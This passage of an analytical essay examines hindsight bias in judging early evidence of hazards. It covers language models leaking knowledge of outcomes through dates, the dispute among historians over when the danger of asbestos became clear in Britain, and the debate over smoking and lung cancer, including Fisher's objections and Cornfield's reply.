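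The date had a significant effect in all six of the 2026 models that Jia tested, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. False dates had even larger effects in some models. The pessimism of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 depended on the date label rather than the figures, and the gap in its predictions was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted them by false date than by true date.

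Simple precautions do not solve the problem. Jia cites work by Li and colleagues in which telling models to disregard anything after a certain date still left a 52% performance gap from true ignorance. An instruction to avoid hindsight also barely helped Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors. Hiding the date removes that cue but leaves the model's knowledge of later events intact. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the other identifying details had a larger effect than the date, 19.4 points against 14.4. Checking whether a model can recognise the period is not enough either. The Qwen model whose results shifted by 19 points in response to the date could name the year of an undated snapshot only 9% of the time.

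These figures come mainly from one task and can be fragile. When Jia ran that Qwen model at a different numerical precision, the effect fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, no longer clearly different from zero. The figures are still good reason to distrust a modern model's opinion of an old hazard, where the problem is probably worse. Even without a date, the word "asbestos" reveals the outcome. Replacing it with "substance X" may not help if the papers still describe mines, insulation and scarred lungs.

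An analyst could adapt the false-date test to measure this. The analyst would swap the names in early studies of a notorious substance and studies of a harmless one, then have the model estimate the danger from each set. If the estimates followed the names, they would not be based on the studies.

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the chosen date. Jia mentions several such efforts, by He and colleagues in 2025 and Yan and colleagues in 2026. Such a model could learn the outcome from its training data only if some texts were misdated or came from later editions with new notes. Its makers could check for such leaks by asking it about well-known later events, on which it should do no better than chance. But much less text is available from before 1935 than from today, so the model may assess a medical paper poorly for reasons unrelated to hindsight. Its training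 data would also include only what people had published, not what a company kept in its files.

A search tool can give a language model knowledge that was kept out of its training. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested search systems that learn from users' earlier searches, though not what language models know about outcomes. With the documents held fixed, it compared a system that could use only earlier searches with one that could also use later ones. Access to later searches raised the share of all relevant documents that appeared in the first 100 results by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, across three collections of documents, two search methods and two ways of ordering the searches. On another set of questions, taken in the order they actually arrived, the gain was 2.7 points.

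These gains are modest, but the same thing could happen when a historian uses a modern search engine. Even if the historian filters for papers published by 1935, the engine may rank them by citations and clicks from the decades since. This would put the paper that later became famous at the top, whereas a reader in 1935 might have had to find it among hundreds of others.

Being able to choose evidence from a finished record is a large advantage. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) gave a language model 181 medical cases and let it request facts about the patient step by step. After three requests, its diagnosis was right in 33.1% of cases. When the model could first read the completed case, without the diagnosis, and pick the three most useful facts, a fresh attempt based on those facts was right in 73.5%. Some requests had produced nothing new, which explained part of the difference,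 but when the number of facts was equal, accuracy with the facts picked in hindsight was still 63.0%. In nearly two-thirds of cases, the model did not find the fact it had ranked first in hindsight within six requests.

Scientists studying a suspected hazard have to decide what to look for before they know which facts will matter. An analyst who gives a model 20 early papers taken from a modern history of asbestos removes much of that difficulty, because the historian chose the papers knowing that asbestos was dangerous. A fair test would supply everything on industrial dusts that a reader in 1935 could have found, including the reassuring reports and the studies of dusts that turned out to be harmless.

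## Asbestos: historians who disagree about the date

Historians of asbestos in Britain disagree by about 30 years over when its danger became clear, although they have read many of the same documents. Asbestos is a group of fibrous, fire-resistant minerals that manufacturers spun into cloth and used in insulation and cars. Its dust causes lung cancer, mesothelioma and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Several writers argue that officials learned of the danger in 1898 and neglected it for three decades. The historian Peter Bartrip argues that nobody had strong evidence until the late 1920s, and that officials then acted quickly.

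### The events

Bartrip (*Too little, too late?*, 1998) disagrees with Gee and Greenberg (*Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume) about when the evidence became decisive, but they largely agree about what happened.

| Year | Event | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reports that asbestos dust harms workers | Unspecified lung damage |
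| 1899 | Montague Murray, a London doctor, sees an asbestos worker with scarred lungs, and describes the case to a government committee in 1906 | Asbestosis, not yet named |
| 1917 | The Factory Inspectorate looks into asbestos and takes no further action | Asbestosis, not yet named |
| 1924 | Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos spinner from Rochdale, dies, and the pathologist William Cooke publishes the case | Asbestosis |
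| 1930 | Edward Merewether and Charles Price report on the health of 363 asbestos workers and on ways to control dust | Asbestosis |
| 1931 | The government issues the Asbestos Industry Regulations | Asbestosis |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected lung cancer risk in workers with 20 years' exposure | Lung cancer |
| 1960 | J. C. Wagner and colleagues link 45 of 47 cases of a rare cancer in South Africa to asbestos | Mesothelioma |

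Deane's remarks appeared in the women inspectors' annual report. Asbestos was one of four dusty trades they watched that year, partly because doctors had attributed some workers' lung injuries to their jobs. Deane wrote that a medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles. She added that where the dust hung in the air of a room, its effects "have been found to be injurious, as might have been expected".

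Murray's patient was 33 and had worked with asbestos for about 14 years. He said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray told the committee that he had only the patient's word for this, and that he had heard factories now took considerable trouble to stop workers inhaling the dust. The committee did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

Merewether and Price (1930) produced the first health study of asbestos workers. Merewether, who did the medical part, found asbestosis in about a quarter of the 363 workers and in none who had worked for less than four years. Among those who had worked for 20 years or more, the proportion was 66% according to Gee and Greenberg, but 80% according to The Independent. The true figures were probably higher, because Merewether examined only people still at work and so missed those who had left because of illness.

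### The case that officials knew early

Morris Greenberg, a doctor and co-author of the Agency's chapter, asked in a 1994 article why the first regulations took so long to follow the first reports. The legal scholar Nick Wikeley subtitled his 1992 article on those regulations "a licence to kill". Both articles fit what Bartrip describes as a broad consensus that regulation came late and that manufacturers, doctors and inspectors share the blame.

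Gee and Greenberg give further evidence from between 1898 and 1930. In 1906 the French factory inspector Denis Auribault reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers. Nellie Kershaw's doctor in Rochdale said that he saw 10 to 12 cases like hers a year. The historian Geoffrey Tweedale, whom they cite, found that by 1930 asbestosis had caused or contributed to at least 12 deaths among workers from two Turner company factories.

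Greenberg (2008), in *Selikoff, asbestos and “la trahison des clercs”*, adds a report from 1910 that is stronger evidence than most of these. The Registrar General, who kept the national record of deaths, told the Factory Inspectorate that five people had died of phthisis in five years at an asbestos factory with fewer than 40 workers. Phthisis was a wasting disease of the lungs, usually tuberculosis. If it normally killed two in every 1,000 such workers a year, the expected number of deaths was 0.4, and five or more would occur by chance in about one such group in 16,000. Britain had so many small workplaces that one of them was likely to have a cluster like this, and tuberculosis spreads among people who share a room, but this cluster was in a trade that inspectors already suspected. Edgar Collis, a medical inspector, promptly visited that factory and two others, and recommended ventilation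 and yearly medical examinations.

Greenberg goes too far in concluding that by 1912 reports from England, France and Italy left "no doubt about the dangers of working with asbestos". A reader in 1912 had a few remarks by inspectors, one patient's history, a cluster of five deaths and some foreign reports, but would also have found reassurance. When British officials asked Canada about its asbestos miners that year, the Canadians answered that the women at one large mine and mill looked strong and healthy, and that lung deaths were no more common in the mining town of Thetford than elsewhere. Greenberg is probably right that this answer was careless, but British officials had no better study to check it against.

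He also calls the charge of hindsight a "spurious defence" that collapsed when American courts forced companies to open their archives. Those archives can show what companies knew and kept to themselves, but they add little support for the date of 1912, which rests on reports that officials and doctors could already read.

Greenberg is more lenient towards individual officials than his date would suggest. Thomas Legge was the United Kingdom's only medical inspector until 1908, and he and his later colleagues had to deal with lead, anthrax, mercury, phosphorus and silicosis, a lung disease caused by stone dust. Greenberg accepts that these did far more damage than "the infant asbestos industry". He also excuses Murray, a busy hospital doctor, and finds no sign of conspiracy in Collis's later silence about asbestos. These excuses are close to Bartrip's argument.

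### The case that the early date is hindsight

Bartrip argues that historians have created an impression of official alarm by gathering scattered remarks. The women inspectors' discussion of asbestos in 1899 took up less than six lines of a 536-page annual report. They mentioned it again in 1901, 1906 and 1911, sometimes to praise a factory's ventilation. The inspectors' reports then did not mention asbestos again until 1928.

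Some retellings overstate the first remark. *Hazards of unsettling the dust*, a 2001 book review in Times Higher Education, describes asbestos as one of the "four most serious occupational dusts of the year". The inspectors wrote that the four trades posed an "easily demonstrated danger" to workers' health, but they did not rank them as the worst. Anyone who reads the later wording first may overestimate how strong the 1898 report was as evidence.

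Bartrip notes that Thomas Oliver's *Dangerous Trades* (1902) refers to asbestos only once in its 891 pages. In that reference, Adelaide Anderson, the chief woman inspector, put the preparation and weaving of asbestos alongside lead and mercury mining as examples of "the most injurious processes known to us now". This is good evidence that Anderson thought the work dangerous, but also that few of her fellow experts were thinking about it, since the rest of the book doesn't mention asbestos.

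The other textbooks Bartrip cites vary in value as evidence. Thomas Arlidge's 1892 survey of occupational diseases omits asbestos, but it came out six years before Deane's report, so it cannot show whether anyone neglected her warning. Collis left asbestos out of his 1915 lectures on dust diseases and a 1921 book, but he must have known about the deaths of 1910 because he had investigated them. His omission suggests that he thought the problem was small or under control. Oliver's own books of 1908 and 1916 are better evidence for Bartrip, because neither mentioned asbestos even though one had more than 100 pages on dusty trades. In 1929 the chest specialist W. Burton Wood could still find nothing about asbestos in the standard works on lung disease.

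The industry was also very small. The 1921 census counted 3,762 asbestos workers in England and Wales. Merewether listed this among the reasons the disease had only recently attracted notice, along with its slow onset, its resemblance to tuberculosis and the tendency of sick workers to leave. Tweedale and Hansen belong to the camp that Bartrip criticises, but they write in *Protecting the workers* that medical knowledge of the hazard grew markedly during the 1920s.

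Bartrip argues that officials moved fast once they had a case to investigate. In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer told them about an asbestos worker with scarred lungs, and Merewether began his inquiry in March. The government issued its regulations on 31 December 1931, 21 months after Merewether's report but 33 years after Deane's.

Bartrip's impression that officials acted quickly depends partly on counting from 1928. Cooke had told the inquest into Kershaw's death that asbestos was the primary cause "beyond reasonable doubt", and published the case in 1924. The inquiry began more than three years later. One case may not have justified a national inquiry, but if it did, the officials of the 1920s were slower than Bartrip suggests.

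### The reply and the rejoinder

Greenberg and Wikeley (1999) replied to Bartrip in a paper that reused his title, *Too little, too late?*, and Bartrip grouped their criticisms into four charges in *Rejoinder*. The account below relies on his quotations and summaries. Because he was their opponent, they may have put some of the charges more strongly in their reply.

Bartrip's critics first charged that a "substantial body of work" had drawn attention to the potential dangers before Merewether began. Bartrip answered that their only support was an error-filled article by Greenberg. He accepted that inspectors had known since 1898 that asbestos, like other industrial dusts, might be harmful. But he said that manufacturers had been reducing the dust and that there was little evidence before the mid-1920s that the workforce was sick.

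In this answer, Bartrip overstated the result of the 1917 inquiry. He wrote in the rejoinder that the inspectors had reached a similar conclusion to Murray, who understood that the industry was successfully keeping dust down. But the finding he had quoted a year earlier was only that no further evidence against asbestos had come to light. Failing to find new cases is much weaker grounds for reassurance than finding that the precautions work. The Inspectorate never published the results, and Bartrip's quotation comes from a paper Merewether wrote more than 15 years after the inquiry.

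The second charge was that Bartrip had caricatured Wikeley by saying he believed the regulations came out of cosy talks between officials and manufacturers. Bartrip pointed out that Wikeley had described the unions as facing a "fait accompli". Bartrip's own article supports Wikeley on the order of events. Inspectors met the manufacturers in July 1930, and a committee of two inspectors and three company representatives then worked out the technical standards. The officials did not send the papers to the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the unions' national body, until April 1931. Bartrip says the employers could change the rules only at the margins, but this was true only of the last stage. By then, their representatives had helped to write the standards on which the rules were mainly based.

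The dispute over the regulations affects the response lag because it bears on when the lag ended. The rules of 1931 covered the dustiest factory processes. The committee decided that no precautions were necessary below the dust level in ordinary spinning, because Merewether had found little disease among spinners. IBAS's *Oral Histories of the Asbestos Tragedy in Scotland* points out that the rules did not protect builders, insulation engineers and many others who handled asbestos. An analyst who counts these regulations as the response will therefore report a much shorter lag than one who counts the new regulations of 1969. Bartrip's defence is that nobody in the 1930s had suggested that light or brief exposure was dangerous.

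The third charge concerned Turner & Newall, the largest company involved, which Greenberg and Wikeley described as "concerned throughout to limit the scope of regulatory control". Bartrip replied with testimony from the time, above all from Legge. Legge was not an obvious ally of employers, since he had resigned from the Inspectorate in 1926 over the government's refusal to ban lead paint and become medical adviser to the TUC. In 1931 he praised the company's ventilation. Critics dismissed this as the endorsement of a sick man, and Bartrip fairly asked what evidence they had that illness had affected Legge's judgment.

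A company praised for its ventilation in 1931 could still have behaved badly later. Bartrip cites Doll's study of lung cancer as research that Turner & Newall assisted. Gee and Greenberg agree that the company asked Doll to do the study, but add that its directors tried to suppress the results. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, argues that the industry exploited such studies to obscure the harm. If so, the published record after the 1930s is a poor guide to what the company knew, and a date based on that record will be later than when the company had decisive evidence.

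The fourth charge was that Bartrip had relied on faulty death statistics. He had noted that factory inspectors recorded 18 deaths from asbestosis in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while asbestos imports had grown more than sevenfold. Greenberg and Wikeley objected that the figures missed many deaths and did not account for the long delay between exposure and disease. Bartrip answered that Merewether and others had trusted the figures at the time.

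That answer explains why officials thought the regulations were working, but it does not show that the regulations worked. The deaths in 1957 came largely from dust inhaled years or decades earlier, when imports were lower, so dividing them by 1957 imports makes the industry look safer than it was. Poor recording could have distorted the comparison in either direction. If doctors missed more cases in 1931, when the disease had only just been named, the true improvement would have been larger than in Bartrip's figures.

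The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Bartrip accepts that, with hindsight, the 1931 regulations covered too few people and allowed too much dust. But he claims the regulators did everything practically possible with what they knew.

### Evidence that nobody looked for

Bartrip's remark that there was little evidence of a sick workforce before the mid-1920s is true of the published British record. How much this matters depends on whether people could not have obtained better evidence or had not looked for it.

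Some of the missing evidence could have been collected at the time. Nobody checked whether the nine people whom Murray's patient described had really died, or examined the other workers at the patient's factory. Gee and Greenberg say that Deane had already proposed the kind of mortality statistics that would have helped. The Registrar General's report of 1910 shows that officials could link deaths to a single small factory, and the same method would have included workers who had left. Merewether later took about 19 months, from March 1928 to October 1929, to carry out his survey and draft the report.

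It is harder to say what such a survey would have found in 1911. Turner Brothers had been running an asbestos factory in Rochdale since 1880, so a few people could have had 20 or even 30 years of exposure by then. If the disease had been half as common as in Merewether's survey, an inspector who examined 100 workers would have seen about 12 cases, though he might have mistaken many for tuberculosis. This guess relies on figures from 1930, which nobody had in 1911.

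In 1898 Deane thought injury was only to be expected from particles as jagged as those of asbestos, which implies a prior probability far above the 2% used earlier as an illustration. But the prior may have fallen afterwards. Collis concluded that crystalline silica was the harmful ingredient of industrial dust, and Merewether wrote that medical research had concentrated on dusts that contained it. The danger of asbestos does not come from crystalline silica, so a well-read doctor in 1920 may have had more reason to dismiss the hazard than Deane had. A history that presents knowledge as growing steadily from the first report will leave out this possible reversal.

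The officials also acted before they had strong evidence. Merewether wrote in 1933 that the findings of 1910 and 1911, including experiments on rats, had given reasonable grounds for suspicion, and that the Factory Department had therefore pressed for ventilation in dusty processes. Bartrip cites similar testimony from John Bridge, the senior medical inspector in 1928. Both men were describing their own department's past, so they may have made it sound more alert than it was. If they were right, the evidence passed the action threshold for a cheap precaution by about 1911 but did not pass the threshold for binding national rules until 1930. Much of the disagreement over the date comes from treating these two thresholds as one.

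A health survey would have cost far less than regulation, and after the five deaths reported in 1910 there was a good case for one. This is the fairest criticism of the Inspectorate, and the quiet inquiry of 1917 only partly answers it. But as with the warnings before the loss of *Challenger*, the cost has to include surveys of every other trade with equally suggestive reports. A historian could test whether asbestos stood out by counting how many of the hazards that inspectors mentioned between 1898 and 1911 later proved serious. If most did, officials had good reason to follow up even brief remarks. If only a few out of dozens did, Bartrip's defence becomes much stronger.

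### Three diseases and one date

Historians who ask when the danger of asbestos became clear often mean all three diseases it causes, but the evidence for each became available at a different time.

| Disease | Early reports | Landmark study | Exposure that causes it | Delay after first exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898 to 1910 | Merewether and Price, 1930 | Mostly 10 years or more | No cases under 4 years in the 1930 study |
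| Lung cancer | 1930s | Doll, 1955 | Mostly 10 years or more | 20 to 25 years |
| Mesothelioma | 1940s and 1950s | Wagner, 1960 | Sometimes only months | About 40 years |

Neither Deane nor Murray warned of cancer. The 1931 regulations may have been late for asbestosis, but nobody had yet connected mesothelioma with asbestos, so Bartrip is right to object when his critics use mesothelioma to fault officials of the 1930s.

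The early warnings are still relevant to the cancers, because less dust would have reduced all three diseases. Someone who ventilated a factory in 1911 to prevent scarred lungs would also have prevented some cancers without knowing it. But the evidence available then could justify only as much dust control as seemed necessary to prevent scarring. A dust level that seemed safe for asbestosis could still be high enough to cause mesothelioma.

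Knowing about the later diseases also lowers the amount of evidence that seems necessary to justify action, because the loss looks larger. Gee and Greenberg open their chapter with an estimate of some 250,000 mesothelioma cases in the European Union over 35 years. An inspector in 1906 could reasonably have estimated the loss as the lives and health of a few thousand factory workers. Anyone who uses the modern figure instead will conclude that even a faint suspicion in 1906 justified drastic measures.

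Evidence suggests that contemporaries could have firmly concluded well before 1955 that asbestos caused lung cancer. American, British and German journals published reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers during the 1930s and 1940s. The German authorities accepted by 1938 that asbestos was the cause and made the cancer eligible for compensation in 1943. They did not know how later studies would turn out, so their decision is better evidence of what could be concluded at the time than any modern rereading of the same reports. It does not show that every competent expert should have agreed, since smoking soon made the cause of any lung cancer harder to establish.

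A weaker piece of evidence from the same period came from a man named Tage, who told the TUC in 1932 about three workers with both asbestosis and cancer. Gee and Greenberg describe him as a freelance investigator, while Bartrip calls him a semi-literate opportunist who only briefly suggested that an inquiry was needed. Tage turned out to be right that the matter needed investigation. But whatever his qualifications, three cases without a comparison group could not have shown that asbestos causes cancer.

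The date for mesothelioma is also disputed. In Hansard (1988), the official record of British parliamentary debates, a member of Parliament challenges a letter's claim that the hazard was recognized after the early 1960s. Gee and Greenberg mention cases from the 1940s and 1950s in people exposed to asbestos, but they treat Wagner's 1960 paper as the first very strong evidence and say that most experts accepted the cause by 1964. The earlier cases show that the disease was reported in people exposed to asbestos before 1960, but not that the evidence could have convinced most specialists by then.

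Long delays create another difficulty, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". If a cancer takes 20 to 25 years to appear, workers who fall ill today were exposed to the dust of 20 to 25 years ago. If factories have become cleaner since then, their owners can say that the figures describe conditions that no longer exist. Nobody can prove them right or wrong for another two decades, by which time conditions may have changed again. At a 1964 conference, researchers who had studied workers in the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory suggested that the special risks to life might have been completely eliminated. A later reader who knows that they were wrong may find the remark reckless, but it was also a guess that their data could not yet test, because too few people had worked only in the cleaner conditions for long enough.

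### The "first warning" as a narrative sentence

In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto coined the term "narrative sentence" for a statement that describes one event by referring to a later one. An example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". The sentence is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last. Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who records everything as it happens, including people's thoughts. Even that record would contain no narrative sentences, because the later events would not yet have occurred.

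Histories of asbestos often describe early reports in terms of what came later. Greenberg writes that the world was "first put on notice" by the women inspectors' reports for 1898, and IBAS refers to the first "official" warnings. Deane, one of the inspectors, wrote that asbestos dust injures workers, but she could not have known that her report was the first of a series or that the series would end with a ban. The phrase "put on notice" also suggests a duty to respond, which needs a separate argument.

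Bartrip also writes this way when it suits his case. He says that in 1898 and for about a decade afterwards, people were "slowly beginning" to appreciate the dangers. Only someone who knows that full appreciation came later can call those years a beginning. To a reader in 1911, the concern might have seemed minor and already fading.

Historians could hardly write without narrative sentences, but these mislead when a writer uses one as evidence of what people knew at the time. A simple check is to replace the sentence with one that a contemporary could have written and see whether the argument still holds. "The world was first put on notice in 1898" becomes "an inspector reported in 1898 that the dust of asbestos, one of four dusty trades under observation, had injured workers". The second version still supports a complaint that nobody investigated for many years, but not the idea that officials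 knew a disaster was coming.

In 1931 Thomas Legge wrote that the Home Office had "set speedily to work" after Cooke's paper. But in a book published posthumously in 1934, he wrote that "in the light of present knowledge" he could not help feeling that people had badly missed opportunities for discovery and prevention. Gee and Greenberg open their chapter with a version of this sentence that includes the words "of asbestos disease". Bartrip quotes it without those words and treats it as the ordinary regret of a man looking back on his career. Legge's phrase about present knowledge supports Bartrip's reading. But according to Greenberg, Legge specifically regretted not having examined the workers at the factory where Murray's patient had worked, which he could have done without later knowledge.

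### Interests on both sides

Greenberg is both a source for this dispute and a party to it. He wrote the 1994 article that Bartrip attacked, the reply to Bartrip and half of the Agency's chapter, so if all three give the same early date, they are not three independent judgments. Tweedale and Hansen received money from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. They thank both Greenberg and Wikeley for comments on their article, which appeared in the same issue of the journal as Bartrip's.

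Bartrip states in his rejoinder that Turner & Newall supported his historical work and gave him unrestricted access to its archive. People were suing the company over asbestos disease, so it had an obvious interest in a late date. Melling, a historian at the University of Exeter, refers in an essay review (2005) to Bartrip's "excursions into historical controversy and polemic". Greenberg's language is no calmer. He calls the industry's defenders its "creatures".

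These interests are a reason to check how each side selected its documents, but they do not show which side is right. Anyone can verify Bartrip's count of lines in the inspectors' reports, regardless of who supported his research. His judgments of the company's good faith deserve more caution because they depend on which letters he chose from a large archive. Greenberg's list of early warnings deserves the same caution because he compiled it from decades of medical and official writing when he already knew what asbestos had done.

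## Smoking and lung cancer: a change in what counted as proof

The dispute over asbestos is largely about how much evidence existed before the late 1920s. For smoking and lung cancer, journals had published strong statistical evidence by 1950, and historians disagree about whether doctors then had good reason to trust the method behind it, the case-control study. In such a study, researchers compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who do not. Few doctors in 1950 were used to this method, but doctors now rely on it routinely. A modern reader may therefore find the 1950 papers more convincing than their first readers did.

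### From the German studies to the Surgeon General

The candidate dates for when the evidence became decisive run from 1939 to 1964. The best-known study is *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), by Doll, a British doctor, and Hill, a British statistician. The best-known defence of such studies is *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), an American review in which Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered the main objections.

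| Year | Who | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Müller, Germany | Compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men | 3 non-smokers among the patients, 14 among the healthy men |
| 1943 | Schairer and Schöniger, Germany | Compared 93 men who had died of lung cancer with 270 men from the city of Jena | Most of the dead men had smoked |
| 1950 | Wynder and Graham, United States | Compared 605 male lung cancer patients with 882 other male patients | 1.3% non-smokers among the lung cancer patients, 14.6% among the others |
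| 1950 | Doll and Hill, Britain | Compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 patients without cancer | Among the men, 0.3% non-smokers against 4.2% |
| 1954 | Doll and Hill, Britain | Followed about 40,000 doctors | Lung cancer deaths rose with the amount smoked |
| 1959 | Cornfield and colleagues, United States | Reviewed the evidence and the objections | No known hidden cause was strong enough to explain the link |
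| 1962 | Royal College of Physicians, Britain | Reviewed the evidence | Smoking causes lung cancer |
| 1964 | US Surgeon General's committee | Reviewed the evidence against stated criteria | Smoking causes cancers of the lung and larynx in men |

Müller's result was already hard to attribute to chance. Of his 86 patients, 56 were heavy smokers, compared with 31 of the 86 healthy men. That difference is about 3.8 standard errors from no effect, the same as for the 1986 result on infant sleeping position. But Müller learned the patients' smoking habits from questionnaires to their relatives and did not say how he learned the healthy men's habits, so the two sets of answers may not be comparable. Schairer and Schöniger obtained their 270 men by sending questionnaires to 700 in Jena, and the men who replied may have differed from those who did not.

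English-language papers seldom cited these studies until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. Doll and Hill did cite Müller, though not the 1943 study. They thought that none of the small inquiries before 1950 was conclusive, but that all pointed the same way.

Four hospital social workers interviewed patients in 20 London hospitals in 1948 and 1949 for Doll and Hill's study. Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds ratio is about 14, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

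Doll and Hill also checked whether the interviewers had influenced the answers. During the interviews, the interviewers wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer. If this belief had affected what they wrote down, those 209 would have appeared to smoke like real lung cancer patients. Instead, their smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease.

Doll and Hill found that patients with lung cancer were no more likely than other patients to say they inhaled. This did not fit the idea that smoking causes lung cancer, because inhaling the smoke should then do more harm. They accepted the finding but did not explain it.

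For their next study, they wrote to about 60,000 British doctors, recorded the smoking habits of the 40,000 or so who replied, and waited to see who died and of what. The first results, in 1954, included only 36 deaths from lung cancer, but nobody could blame the link with smoking on patients' memories or on interviewers who knew the diagnosis. In the United States, Hammond and Horn followed a much larger group and put smokers' risk of lung cancer at 10.7 times that of non-smokers.

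### Why able contemporaries hesitated

The editors of the *British Medical Journal* published Doll and Hill's paper with an editorial, *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950). They called the paper's implications very serious and agreed that proof would have to be statistical rather than clinical. They also pointed to a shortage of convincing experiments and did not say directly whether doctors should advise patients to stop smoking.

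For infectious diseases, doctors had learned to look for a germ they could isolate from patients and use to produce the disease in the laboratory. Smoking could not meet that kind of test, since most smokers never get lung cancer and some non-smokers do. Mark Parascandola, an epidemiologist who has written on the history of his field, describes the acceptance of such partial causes in the 1950s as a radical change, according to *State-of-the-Art Legal Defenses and Shifty Paradigms*, a lawyer's blog post. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the Royal College's report, notes that the British researcher Ernest Kennaway had pointed to cigarettes in 1947, but his work carried little weight because doctors did not regard a statistical correlation as a proper explanation.

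Some of the doubt came from people who understood statistics. Parascandola (2004), in *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette*, writes that a substantial number of senior biostatisticians and epidemiologists had concerns about the evidence. Statistical methods were only beginning to enter medicine, and these specialists feared that untrained investigators would misuse them.

But the method's novelty cannot fully explain the hesitation. The *Journal*'s editors noted that medical textbooks already accepted betel-nut chewing as a cause of mouth cancer, although nobody could easily calculate how often chewers developed it. Doctors, many of whom smoked, had therefore accepted at least one cause of cancer on weaker statistics than they now had for smoking.

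Laboratory evidence arrived in 1953, when Wynder, Graham and colleagues painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and 44% developed skin cancer. The Cancer Research Institute, an American charity, writes that "in retrospect" this work should have settled the question. A sceptic at the time could fairly have objected that a result on mouse skin might not apply to human lungs. Even in 1964, the Surgeon General's committee had ten studies in which researchers had applied tobacco products to animals' lungs or windpipes, and the results were negative or of uncertain significance.

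The studies of 1950 all used the case-control method, so repeating them could not show whether the method itself was at fault. Suppose that a doctor in 1950 saw a 30% chance that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and a 20% chance that a flaw common to all case-control studies would produce the link even if smoking were harmless. If smoking is a cause, the studies are certain to find the link, so their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.2, or 5. That raises the doctor's 30% to about 68%, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would not raise it further. A modern reader who also starts at 30% but puts the chance of such a flaw at 1% can use a ratio of 100, and reaches about 98% from the same papers.

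The invented figures also show why the doctor's doubts were a poor reason not to tell patients about the risk. A probability of 68% fell short of proof, but it was far above any sensible threshold for telling them.

### Fisher's objection

R. A. Fisher, the most eminent critic, had done more than anyone to establish the randomised experiment. In his 1958 lecture *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he dismissed 19 confirmations of Doll and Hill's findings as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". When two things go together, he argued, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Randomisation rules out the last two possibilities because chance decides who receives the treatment. But no one could run such an experiment on smoking, because it would mean ordering some teenagers to smoke and forbidding others to do so.

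Fisher suggested that certain genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. His evidence in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) came from German twins. Among 51 pairs of identical twins, 12 (24%) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (52%). A critic objected that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher then produced British data on 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, of which only four differed in their smoking habits.

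This was good evidence that genes influence smoking. For his theory to hold, the same genes also had to cause lung cancer, and he had no data on that. He could only say that genes were known to affect other cancers.

The inhaling result gave Fisher a better argument. Heavy smokers in Britain inhaled more often than light smokers, and they also had more lung cancer. There should therefore have been more inhalers among the cancer patients even if inhaling had no effect, yet there were slightly fewer. Fisher was fair to press Doll and Hill on this, and he rightly complained that they had left the question out of their survey of doctors. In 1964, however, the Surgeon General's committee reported that most studies with adequate data showed a higher risk among smokers who inhaled.

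Fisher's argument was weakest in explaining the rise in lung cancer. Recorded deaths in England and Wales had grown from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and a population's genes cannot change that fast. In letters he collected in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he conceded that genes did not explain the increase but argued that smoking did not explain it either. He wrote that women's smoking had increased far more than men's over 50 years, while lung cancer had increased faster in men.

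Doll and Hill's 1950 paper had already shown that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started. A careful reader in 1957 could therefore have rejected Fisher's argument without any later evidence. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, the trend over time led scientists to reject the genetic theory in the 1950s. A study of identical twins with different smoking habits, a far more direct test of the theory, did not appear until 1996.

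Fisher also predicted that it would be "as clear in retrospect, as it is now in logic" that the data did not justify the conclusion. He was wrong about smoking, and his reputation on the subject has suffered. But dismissing his whole argument because it led to the wrong answer is outcome bias, since shared causes do explain many associations.

### Cornfield's reply

Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues calculated how powerful Fisher's proposed gene would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, rather than trying to prove that no such gene existed.

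Suppose that smoking is harmless. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene, p₀ the share of non-smokers who carry it, and R the number of times by which it multiplies the risk of lung cancer. Smokers will then appear to be at higher risk than non-smokers by this ratio:

apparent ratio = [1 + p₁(R − 1)] / [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

This ratio cannot exceed p₁/p₀, however large R is. It also cannot exceed R, and it equals R only if every smoker carries the gene and no non-smoker does. So if smokers appear to have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers and must multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine.

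If 20% of non-smokers carried the gene, 180% of smokers would have to carry it, which is impossible. If 5% of non-smokers and 90% of smokers carried it, the gene would have to multiply the risk of cancer by about 19. If 5% of non-smokers and 25% of smokers carried it, the apparent ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' could be at most 5, even if every carrier got cancer and nobody else did.

Cornfield and colleagues wrote that nobody had found or even suggested a factor of that strength. Their argument was not a proof, because such a factor could still exist. But after 1959 a sceptic could no longer just say that some shared cause might explain the link, and had to name one that almost completely separated smokers from non-smokers and was at least as dangerous as cigarettes appeared to be.

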